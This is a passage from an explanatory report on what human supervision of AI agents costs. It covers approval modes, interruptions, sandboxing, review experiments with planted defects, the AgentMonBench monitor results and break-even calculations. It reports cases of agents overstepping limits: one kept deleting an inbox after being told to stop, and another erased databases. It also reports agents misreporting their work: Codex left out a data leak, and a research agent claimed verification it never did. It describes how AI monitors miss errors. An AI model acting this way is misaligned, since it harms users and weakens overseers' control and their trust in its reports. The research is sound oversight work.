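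Anthropic also looked at sessions its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic sells the product, and it compares auto mode with people who click through prompts while doing something else. The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points to the 11% that it misses. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

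### Watching and interrupting

A person who does not approve actions one by one can still watch the run and step in. Anthropic's February study measured how often Claude Code users do this. It divided sessions into turns, each beginning when Claude Code starts working and ending when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a typical user was back in the conversation within a minute. Long unattended runs were rare. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

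People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the work.

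The increase in interruptions fits that explanation, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions happened for reasons other than catching an error. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already received enough help or wanted to do the next part themselves.

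On the public programming interface, where other companies build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. So agents tended to get less supervision on the work where they were more likely to need it. Both percentages are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

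The study covers only Anthropic's models, and the Claude Code results mostly concern programming, where people can test an agent's work fairly easily. Anthropic could not link public API calls into whole runs or see whether someone reviewed the result later. Part of the move away from approvals may also reflect the product's default at the time, which started every new user with approvals on.

The closest update is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. The update does not repeat the earlier figures for approvals and interruptions, which are probably out of date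 because by August a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and auto mode then became the default.

Watching also becomes harder when one person runs several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex had three or more agents working at once at some point each week. Someone with three simultaneous 40-minute runs would need two hours to give each one 40 minutes of attention.

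A person could instead check at chosen points. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the decisive error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, which would be about seven minutes into a 40-minute run. A check after ten minutes could prevent half an hour of wasted work if the person recognised the error. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation points during a task with a single check at the end, and Salerno and colleagues report that its 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

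An interruption helps only if it arrives in time and the agent obeys it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A model can fail to follow a written instruction to ask first, whereas a permission prompt in the scaffold blocks the action until someone answers.

### Letting the agent ask

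An agent that stops to ask takes up a person's time only when it needs something. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

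Data from outside the company are less favourable. SWE-chat (2026) collects real coding-agent sessions from public software projects, with data up to September. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of the Claude Code turns analysed, or 50.2% counting interruptions. Agents asked for clarification in 3.4%. The difference suggests that users discover far more problems than agents ask about, although a question would not have prevented every correction.

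A question that takes seconds to answer can hold up a run for hours if nobody sees it. An employee who leaves an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped after five minutes to wait for an answer.

This method cannot catch errors that the agent doesn't recognise. An agent that treats a made-up search result as real, for example, has no reason to ask about it. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

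EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports OpenAI's latest estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without human intervention. In October 2026, the share was 46% for tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents still needed help or did not finish in more than half of the October tasks in each group.

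### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limits on access work even when nobody is watching the agent. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete the wrong one. A sandbox, which is an environment isolated from other systems, extends this protection to most of what an agent might do.

Companies that use agents in real work rely heavily on such limits. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers. Other teams let an agent make changes in a sandbox and run automatic checks before any change reaches the real system. Another gives the agent the same permissions as the employee using it.

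Companies also limit how many steps an agent can take before it returns to a person. In 2025 survey data on 60 systems in pilot or regular use, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps on an OSWorld 2.0 task, so a person intervening every ten steps would do so about ten times per task, although the survey's respondents may have counted steps differently. Many respondents came through the researchers' professional networks and events. Companies may allow longer runs now that the models are better.

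Most of the work of limiting an agent's access is in the setup. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. An employer can reuse that setup for many runs of the same task, whereas a person has to approve or watch each run.

Limits on access also rule out some tasks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant an agent read-only access, but 58.9% said they would never let one into their email or other personal information. An agent barred from email could not complete the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0, because the receipts are in the inbox. With read-only access to the email and bank accounts, the agent could collect the evidence and save the claim as a draft for the employee to submit. It could not send an email or file a wrong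 claim, but the draft could still contain a wrong amount.

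## Checking a long run after it has finished

An employee who gets a draft expense claim from an agent has to find a wrong amount before correcting it. Errors are harder to find in longer runs, and experiments published in 2026 show that people miss many of them even in work that takes a few minutes.

### Why length makes review harder

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens per task on OSWorld 2.0, where tasks take a person a median of 96 minutes. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that output is 168,000 words, or more than 11 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Users may never see much of this text, but reading even a quarter of it would take longer than doing the median task by hand, so reviewers of long runs rely on a selection from the record.

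The selection can leave out choices that the agent never mentioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex had to pick the best configuration for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. One candidate used 80 extra training examples and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 75%. Codex chose it and reported the gain, but eight of the extra examples were altered versions of the records used to measure accuracy, which made the comparison unfair. The final report did not mention this, so its reader had no reason to ask where the examples came from.

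Reviewers also lack the understanding that comes from doing the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. One compared an agent's code to another person's handwriting, which takes longer to read than your own. Another spent a long time working out how the agent's code fitted together in order to make a very small change, such as changing a font size.

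Some errors cause harm before anyone reviews the run. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite cases ranging from deleted files to databases that Replit's coding agent erased.

Corrections add to the review time. When developers asked an agent to fix a fault, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. If each review takes 20 minutes and the work needs three reviews, reviewing takes an hour.

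### How developers review in practice

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers rarely watched agents at work and talked most about reviewing the results. How closely they reviewed code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

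Many developers took shortcuts when checking the agent's work. Some read its plan and assumed it had followed it, so they could not tell if it had done something different. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although several recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests. Developers also skimmed summaries, explanations and function names for anything odd, which can reveal an unnecessary function but is unlikely to reveal that one is missing.

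In unfamiliar areas, the developers tended to trust the agent. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when their answers were similar. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but both may misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

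These developers delegated fairly small tasks, often after splitting up larger ones, and Dhanorkar and colleagues note that this made the results easier to review. The shortcuts may work less well on a run that lasts all day.

### An experiment with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors people miss, which interviews can't show. Its 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each used a coding agent to write six short functions, and the researchers controlled what the agent produced. The code was correct for two functions, failed the automatic checks for two, and had a silent defect, meaning an error the checks did not detect, for the other two.

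Participants had to pass the checks before handing over their code, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

| What the function does | Planted defect | Defects fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
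| Merges overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Lists who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Reports each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Orders a waiting list | Keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merges duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
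| Totals members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, while participants' average confidence that they had met every requirement stayed close to 4 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5. An employer therefore can't use reviewers' confidence to decide which work needs another review.

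Most participants who missed a defect had looked for problems, going beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases, which make up more than half of the misses, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, their own test exposed the defect but they didn't realise it. In four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

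A useful check for the billing task is to enter a charge and an equal refund. The balance should be zero, and it won't be if the code ignores refunds. Rerunning the supplied example may not reveal this error, and testing with a cancelled charge does not.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so the difference does not prove that longer reviews catch more defects. Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

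After three tasks, participants saw their results. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks tested the right thing in the second half, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but showing reviewers what they missed still looks like a cheap way for an employer to improve reviews.

Participants also fixed more of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure (12 of 24) than of those that came after a correct task in between (1 of 11). Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, people would be bad at spotting a single error in a long, mostly correct record.

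### Summaries and links to evidence

One possible remedy is to present the record better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser through Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that shows the agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

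In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two participants noticed. In a food-ordering task, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two of them.

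The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. Another was a written explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots. The third was a specification that listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made, also with links to screenshots. Participants could open the full log in every case.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of all answers | Average time |
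|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of these differences. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly.

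For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the ordinary log and half with the new interface, and had about five minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

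| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught as many wrong answers with the ordinary log as with the new interface. The two extra correct judgments with the new interface came from accepting right answers. Participants also seemed to catch errors about 40 seconds sooner with it, although the confidence interval includes zero. They were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which could make them less likely to recheck those answers.

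Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each requirement marked complete added to this false confidence. They prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's log, so reviewers saw a tick even beside requirements that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete.

The list of assumptions is still useful. Participants praised it, and it raises questions only the user can answer, such as whether the family lives in Washington State.

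### The agent's own tests

Agents often report that they have tested their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found that they tried to check a finished solution 99.5% of the time. When a check signalled an error, it was right 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors their checks had correctly exposed. The repair rate ranged from 24% for the weakest agent to 76% for the best.

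A failed check deserves a reviewer's attention because it is much stronger evidence of a problem than a passed check is of correct work. Likewise, project maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the official tests.

Reviewers can learn more by writing their own test based on the request instead of the code. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found the defect. Reviewers can check an expense claim the same way. If a late email changed the hotel dates, they can work out the new cost from the receipt and compare it with the form.

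Checking a run after it has finished works less well in fields such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to check the work, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*.

### AI monitors

An AI monitor is a model that reads the record of an agent's work and picks out what a person should look at. AgentMonBench, published by Sun and colleagues in October 2026, measures how well models do this in software engineering. It has three parts with 100 cases each.

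SpecGAP deletes several requirements from a project's description and tests whether a monitor can find the behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers. One example is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of AI models.

SilentSwap leaves the description intact and makes five changes to the code, all of which pass the existing tests. For example, the monitor might have to find that a program meant to count only exact matches now accepts answers with a similar meaning.

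FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. Each record stops just before the user objected, for example to a clean-up that would have deleted data they wanted to keep. The monitor has to identify the decision that led to the objection.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best scores for identifying the right behaviour, change or decision were 0.49 on SpecGAP, 0.69 on SilentSwap and 0.51 on FeedbackTrace. Two other models scored the answers against references that people had checked. The monitors' instructions included two hints that they would not get in real use: every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision to find, and every SilentSwap project contained exactly five changes.

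The paper also tests an evidence-linked view of the record. Software groups the record into activities using fixed rules rather than a model, and links each item to its source. This view raised the best scores only slightly, to 0.56, 0.73 and 0.52, but helped most models find the right evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 60% of the FeedbackTrace sessions, up from 48%.

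A monitor saves time only if it doesn't flag runs that need no attention. Sun and colleagues tested this with three of the models, using 50 sessions that contained a decision the user should know about and 50 that did not. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to 100 runs, assuming that 10 contain such a decision.

| Monitor and input | Flagged when needed | Flagged when not needed | Alerts per 100 runs | Alerts that are right |
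|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw record | 90% | 88% | 88 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, linked view | 94% | 84% | 85 | 11% |
| Kimi K3, raw record | 50% | 40% | 41 | 12% |
| Kimi K3, linked view | 58% | 30% | 33 | 18% |
| GLM-5.3, raw record | 46% | 36% | 37 | 12% |
| GLM-5.3, linked view | 54% | 16% | 20 | 27% |

With the raw record, Luna's alerts are hardly better than picking runs at random. GLM-5.3 with the linked view is much more useful, since a person would review 20 runs instead of 100, but they would still find only about five of the ten decisions. Each percentage comes from 50 sessions, so it could be off by 10 points or more. The eight models did not include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, and newer monitors may do better.

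A correct answer can also mislead monitors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that found the right essay title but wrongly reported that it had independently verified every condition in the question. Many of the models that checked the run found no error. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds that model verifiers agree with people less about how an agent worked than about whether it succeeded, partly because judging the process is more subjective.

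In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### What a person still has to verify

When a model writes the summary or raises the alerts, the reviewer has to check the model's work as well as the agent's. The right check depends on how the error arose. In 44 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, an agent or tool had checked something and wrongly approved it. In 16 of those runs the original error was an invented fact, so the checker should have looked for the fact's source. In four, an agent had misread a file or page, so the checker should have looked at the original. In two, the instructions were faulty, which the checker could have found only by comparing them with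 the user's request.

For an expense claim, the reviewer should open the receipts cited in the summary and check that the amounts match, since a link shows only that a document exists. The reviewer should also look at the form itself, because a log can record an entry that the website did not save, as with the missing item in the food order.

The summary's list of requirements may be incomplete, so the reviewer should compare it with the original request and the company's rules. For instance, if the monitor missed the late email, the summary will have no tick or warning for it. The employee also has to decide anything that depends on their knowledge or preferences, such as whether a dinner was for business.

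Someone also has to review some of the runs the monitor did not flag. In the example with GLM-5.3 and the linked view, about 80 of 100 runs raise no alert, and between four and five of those contain a decision the user should know about. A reviewer who picked unflagged runs at random would read about 17 to find one of them. This is too slow to catch every miss, but it gives an employer a rough estimate of how many there are.

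### Runs that last for hours

All the evidence on human review comes from short tasks. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the work was a single function, and participants spent an average of 6 to 10 minutes on each task with a silent defect. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants had about five minutes to judge one answer. The developers in the interviews handed over small pieces of work. None of these studies shows what share of errors a person would catch after an agent had worked for eight hours, or how long an adequate review would take.

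Results may be worse for long runs. Many participants in the web study checked an answer by redoing the task, which would defeat the purpose of delegating a day's work. A long run also has room for more errors. If a run contains three silent defects and a reviewer has an independent 39% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all three is about 6%. But summaries and monitors might help more with a record too long for anyone to read in full than they did with five-minute tasks.

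AgentMonBench has some longer records, though it tests models rather than people. On average, three monitors reading the raw record cited a correct piece of evidence 67% of the time in the shortest third of the FeedbackTrace sessions (median about 9,500 tokens) and 42% of the time in the longest third (median about 86,000 tokens). The long sessions may also have been harder in other ways. Opus 4.8 writes well over twice as many tokens in an average OSWorld 2.0 task as the median for that longest third.

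An employer can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch in long runs by planting errors in the finished work before the review. Suppose someone plants 20 errors across a batch of runs, and the reviewers find 8 of those and 10 real ones. They found 40% of the planted errors, so the batch probably contained about 25 real errors, of which 15 remain. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the agent's own, so the planted errors should resemble mistakes that reviewers have missed before.

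## Calculating supervision cost for a particular use

An employer who knows how many errors its reviewers miss has one of the inputs for deciding whether to give an agent a task at all. The agent saves labour only if the human time it still needs is less than the time the task takes by hand. On average, that human time per task is

instruction + watching + review + (chance of failure × repair time) + (chance of a missed error × harm)

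Watching includes approving actions and answering the agent's questions. Harm, also in minutes, is the time someone later spends dealing with an error that nobody caught. Some harms, such as leaked customer records, are hard to express in minutes, and an employer may prefer not to give the agent tasks that could cause them.

### A 96-minute task

Suppose a task takes a person 96 minutes by hand, the median in OSWorld 2.0. The person spends 10 minutes instructing the agent and 20 minutes reviewing the result, and doesn't watch the run. The agent succeeds 20.6% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on that benchmark, and the person catches every failure in review.

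If each failure means redoing the task, the person spends an average of 10 + 20 + 0.794 × 96, or 106 minutes, which is ten minutes more than doing the work by hand. If half of the agent's work can be kept, a repair takes 48 minutes and the average falls to 68 minutes, 28 less than by hand. The completion score is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether this agent is worth using.

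The partial score gives a rough estimate of repair time. Opus 4.8 missed 45.2% of its checkpoints on average. If repair time were proportional to missed checkpoints, repairs would average 43 minutes per task, bringing the total to 73 minutes. METR's staff estimated that repairing an agent's code in 2025 took a little over half as long as writing it by hand, which is close to the assumption that half of the agent's work can be kept.

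| Change to the example | Minutes if failures are redone | Minutes if half is kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 68 |
| Review takes 5 minutes | 91 | 53 |
| Review takes 40 minutes | 126 | 88 |
| Agent succeeds 41.7% of the time | 86 | 58 |
| Agent succeeds 80% of the time | 49 | 40 |

When failures have to be redone, the agent must succeed more than 31% of the time to save any time, because instruction and review take 30 of the 96 minutes the person would need to do the task alone. As the success rate rises, those 30 minutes come to make up most of the person's total time. Even an agent that never failed would make the person only 3.2 times as fast.

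An agent can save time and still cost more than that time is worth. At $60 an hour, 28 minutes of a person's time is worth $28, but Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in the setting that gave the 20.6%. GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort averaged $7.39 on a subset of the same benchmark, so this may be less of a problem with newer agents.

### The harm from missed errors

The example so far assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. The next table keeps the 20-minute review and the 48-minute repairs and varies only the share of failures caught. The last column gives the harm per missed failure at which the agent stops saving time.

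| Failures caught | Human time before harm | Missed failures per 100 tasks | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68 minutes | 0 | None |
| 90% | 64 minutes | 8 | 6 hours 39 minutes |
| 60% | 53 minutes | 32 | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| 40% | 45 minutes | 48 | 1 hour 47 minutes |

The figures in the second column improve as the reviewer catches fewer failures, because unnoticed failures take up no repair time. An employer who timed only the work would conclude that the least careful reviewer benefited most from the agent. The share of failures caught in the bottom row is close to the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in the experiment with planted errors. Many agent failures, such as a half-empty form, are easier to spot than those defects, so reviewers should usually catch a larger share.

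*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes reporting this break-even harm whenever a tool saves time but lets more errors through. The break-even harm is the time saved per task divided by the increase in missed errors per task. Only the increase counts, because people also make mistakes when they work by hand. If people working by hand left errors in 5 of 100 tasks, the 90% row would have three extra errors per 100 tasks instead of eight, and the break-even harm would be about 18 hours.

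Lijo applies the calculation to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got the right answer. Using GPT-4 this way saved an average of 11.5 minutes per consultant but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a trial of a current agent needs to measure the same two things, the time saved per task and the increase in wrong answers.

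In the 96-minute example with half the work kept, raising the success rate by one percentage point saves about half a minute per task on average, which offsets half a minute of extra review. If a missed error takes ten hours to put right, a one-point rise in the rate of missed errors adds an average of six minutes per task, about as much as a 12-point drop in the success rate. Whether to use the agent for such work depends mainly on the rate of missed errors. Review time and repair time matter more when errors are quick to fix later.

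### How long a review should take

Review time and missed errors are not independent, since a longer review should catch more. Lijo models the trade-off by assuming that a draft contains at most one important defect and that a steady search finds it after *κ* minutes on average. The chance that a review of *V* minutes misses the defect is then e^(−*V*/*κ*). If the draft is defective with probability *q*, a repair takes *F* minutes and a missed defect costs *H*, the review time that minimises the total is

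*V* = *κ* ln(*q*(*H* − *F*)/*κ*)

When the logarithm is negative, the draft isn't worth reviewing.

Lijo's illustrative value for *κ* is five minutes. With this value, the formula gives a best review time of 22 minutes for the agent that fails 79.4% of the time, if a repair takes 48 minutes and a missed failure does ten hours of harm. If a missed failure does one hour of harm, the best review takes about three minutes, although it misses about half the failures.

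Review time falls slowly as the agent improves. If an error that gets through does ten hours of harm, cutting the agent's failure rate from 79.4% to 7.9% shortens the review by about 11 minutes. About 0.9% of tasks go out with an error in both cases, because the reviewer spends less time checking the better agent's work. That share falls only once the agent's failure rate drops below 0.9%, when review is no longer worthwhile.

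These exact results depend on the assumed search curve. Lijo finds that the relationship changes with other curves, but a reviewer who overrates the agent still checks no more than one who rates it accurately, and misses at least as many errors. In the main model, with *κ* at five minutes, a reviewer who believes the agent fails a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of actual time. But counting the harm from the extra missed errors, that reviewer is 33.5 minutes worse off, provided the believed rate is still high enough to justify some checking.

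Lijo tested how the expected error rate affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs against company filings. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure and the reviewer knew it, no wrong figures got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs, all in lines the reviewer had not looked up. The instructions also stated the cost of checking and of errors, so the result can't be applied directly to people. But it suggests that employers should not give reviewers a benchmark score as if it were the error rate in their own work.

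### GDPval's estimates of review and rework

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made a similar calculation with measured review times. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare a model's output with a human expert's without being told which is which. The human experts took an average of 404 minutes per task on the 220 tasks in the public subset. Graders took 109 minutes to assess a task the first time they saw it, and the paper uses this as the review time.

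In the paper's "try, then fix" scenario, an expert has the model do the task, reviews the output, and redoes the task by hand if the output isn't good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, review took 109 minutes, and doing the task by hand took 404 minutes. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time, so 39% of outputs are treated as good enough. The average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. In another scenario, the expert has the model try again until an output is good enough. Each try takes 113.5 minutes including review, and success takes 1/0.39 tries on average, so the average total is 291 minutes.

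| Model | Preferred to expert's work | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost advantage, one try | Cost advantage, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

Figures below 1 mean that the model made the expert slower or the work more expensive. With GPT-4o, the expert would review about eight outputs to get one good one, which would take more than twice as long as doing the task by hand. At these review times, the model must succeed about 28% of the time to save any labour. If review time were left out, GPT-5 would look 90 times as fast as the expert.

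The repeated-tries estimates assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, so the estimates may be too high. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that they are too low, because an expert would improve the instruction after each failure and review the next output faster.

The standard for accepting an output matters more than either adjustment. The calculation rejects every output that graders did not prefer to the expert's version. Other experts reviewed a sample of the losing outputs and judged about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the human version. If an employer redid only the bad and catastrophic outputs, about 18% of the total, the average time would fall to 185 minutes and the speedup would rise to 2.2.

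Lijo calculates that GPT-5's speedup in this workflow lies between 1.12, if the expert redoes every losing output, and 3.56, if no output needs repair. Newer models produce better work than GPT-5, but even a perfect model couldn't exceed a speedup of about 3.7 here unless review became faster.

GDPval's estimates leave out part of the supervision cost, the time spent writing prompts that contain all the necessary context. An expert who spent more than 44 minutes writing a prompt would lose the whole saving from one try with GPT-5. Shorter prompts might take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were cut to 42% of their length.

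The estimates also assume that the reviewer catches every bad output, and they exclude the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3% of the losing outputs they re-examined as catastrophic, equivalent to nearly 2% of all GPT-5's outputs. If reviewers missed all of these, an average harm of about 47 hours each would cancel the time saved. However, the paper also leaves out the review that a human expert's work would normally get, which makes the model look worse by comparison.

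### Reviewing only some of the work

An employer can also save time by reviewing only the outputs most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much review an agent needs under such a policy. Its framework, READY, looks for the cheapest policy that meets a required level of reliability for the agent and its reviewers together.

The study tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the agent searches a patient's record to decide whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It then gives a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The policy accepts verdicts above a chosen confidence level and sends the rest to a clinician.

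If the policy accepts a share *c* of the cases without review, the accepted verdicts are right with probability *a*, and clinicians get the others right with probability *h*, the overall reliability is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus (1 − *c*) times the cost of a review. No clinicians took part in the study, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *h* is 90%.

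Each system's confidence level was chosen using half of the cases and tested on the other half. The chosen level had to reach 81% reliability on the first half, five points above the 76% target, to allow for luck. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability in the second half was at least 76%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review but needed different amounts of it.

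| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on cases accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The third row is calculated from the other published figures. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right and wrong verdicts better, so fewer errors remained among the cases that skipped review. If cases had been picked for review at random, both systems would have needed to send almost half of them to a clinician to reach 81%. Per 1,000 cases, the two systems differ by 96 reviews, or 16 hours of a clinician's time at ten minutes per review.

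Part of the difference may come from how finely each system grades its confidence, because a policy can only set its cutoff between values the system gives. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different values, and the only cutoff that met the target sent every case to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and separated right from wrong verdicts better, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's nearest usable cutoff was much stricter than necessary. Comparing systems at several targets is fairer than comparing them at one.

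The 76% target is also low for medical work. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review. No policy could exceed 90% reliability, because the study assumes the clinicians are right 90% of the time. A real review rate would depend on the clinicians' accuracy on the cases they received. Those cases are probably harder than average, so 90% may be too optimistic. READY's basic measure of reliability also counts every wrong verdict equally, although an employer can add a separate limit on severe errors.

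### How often to check a long run

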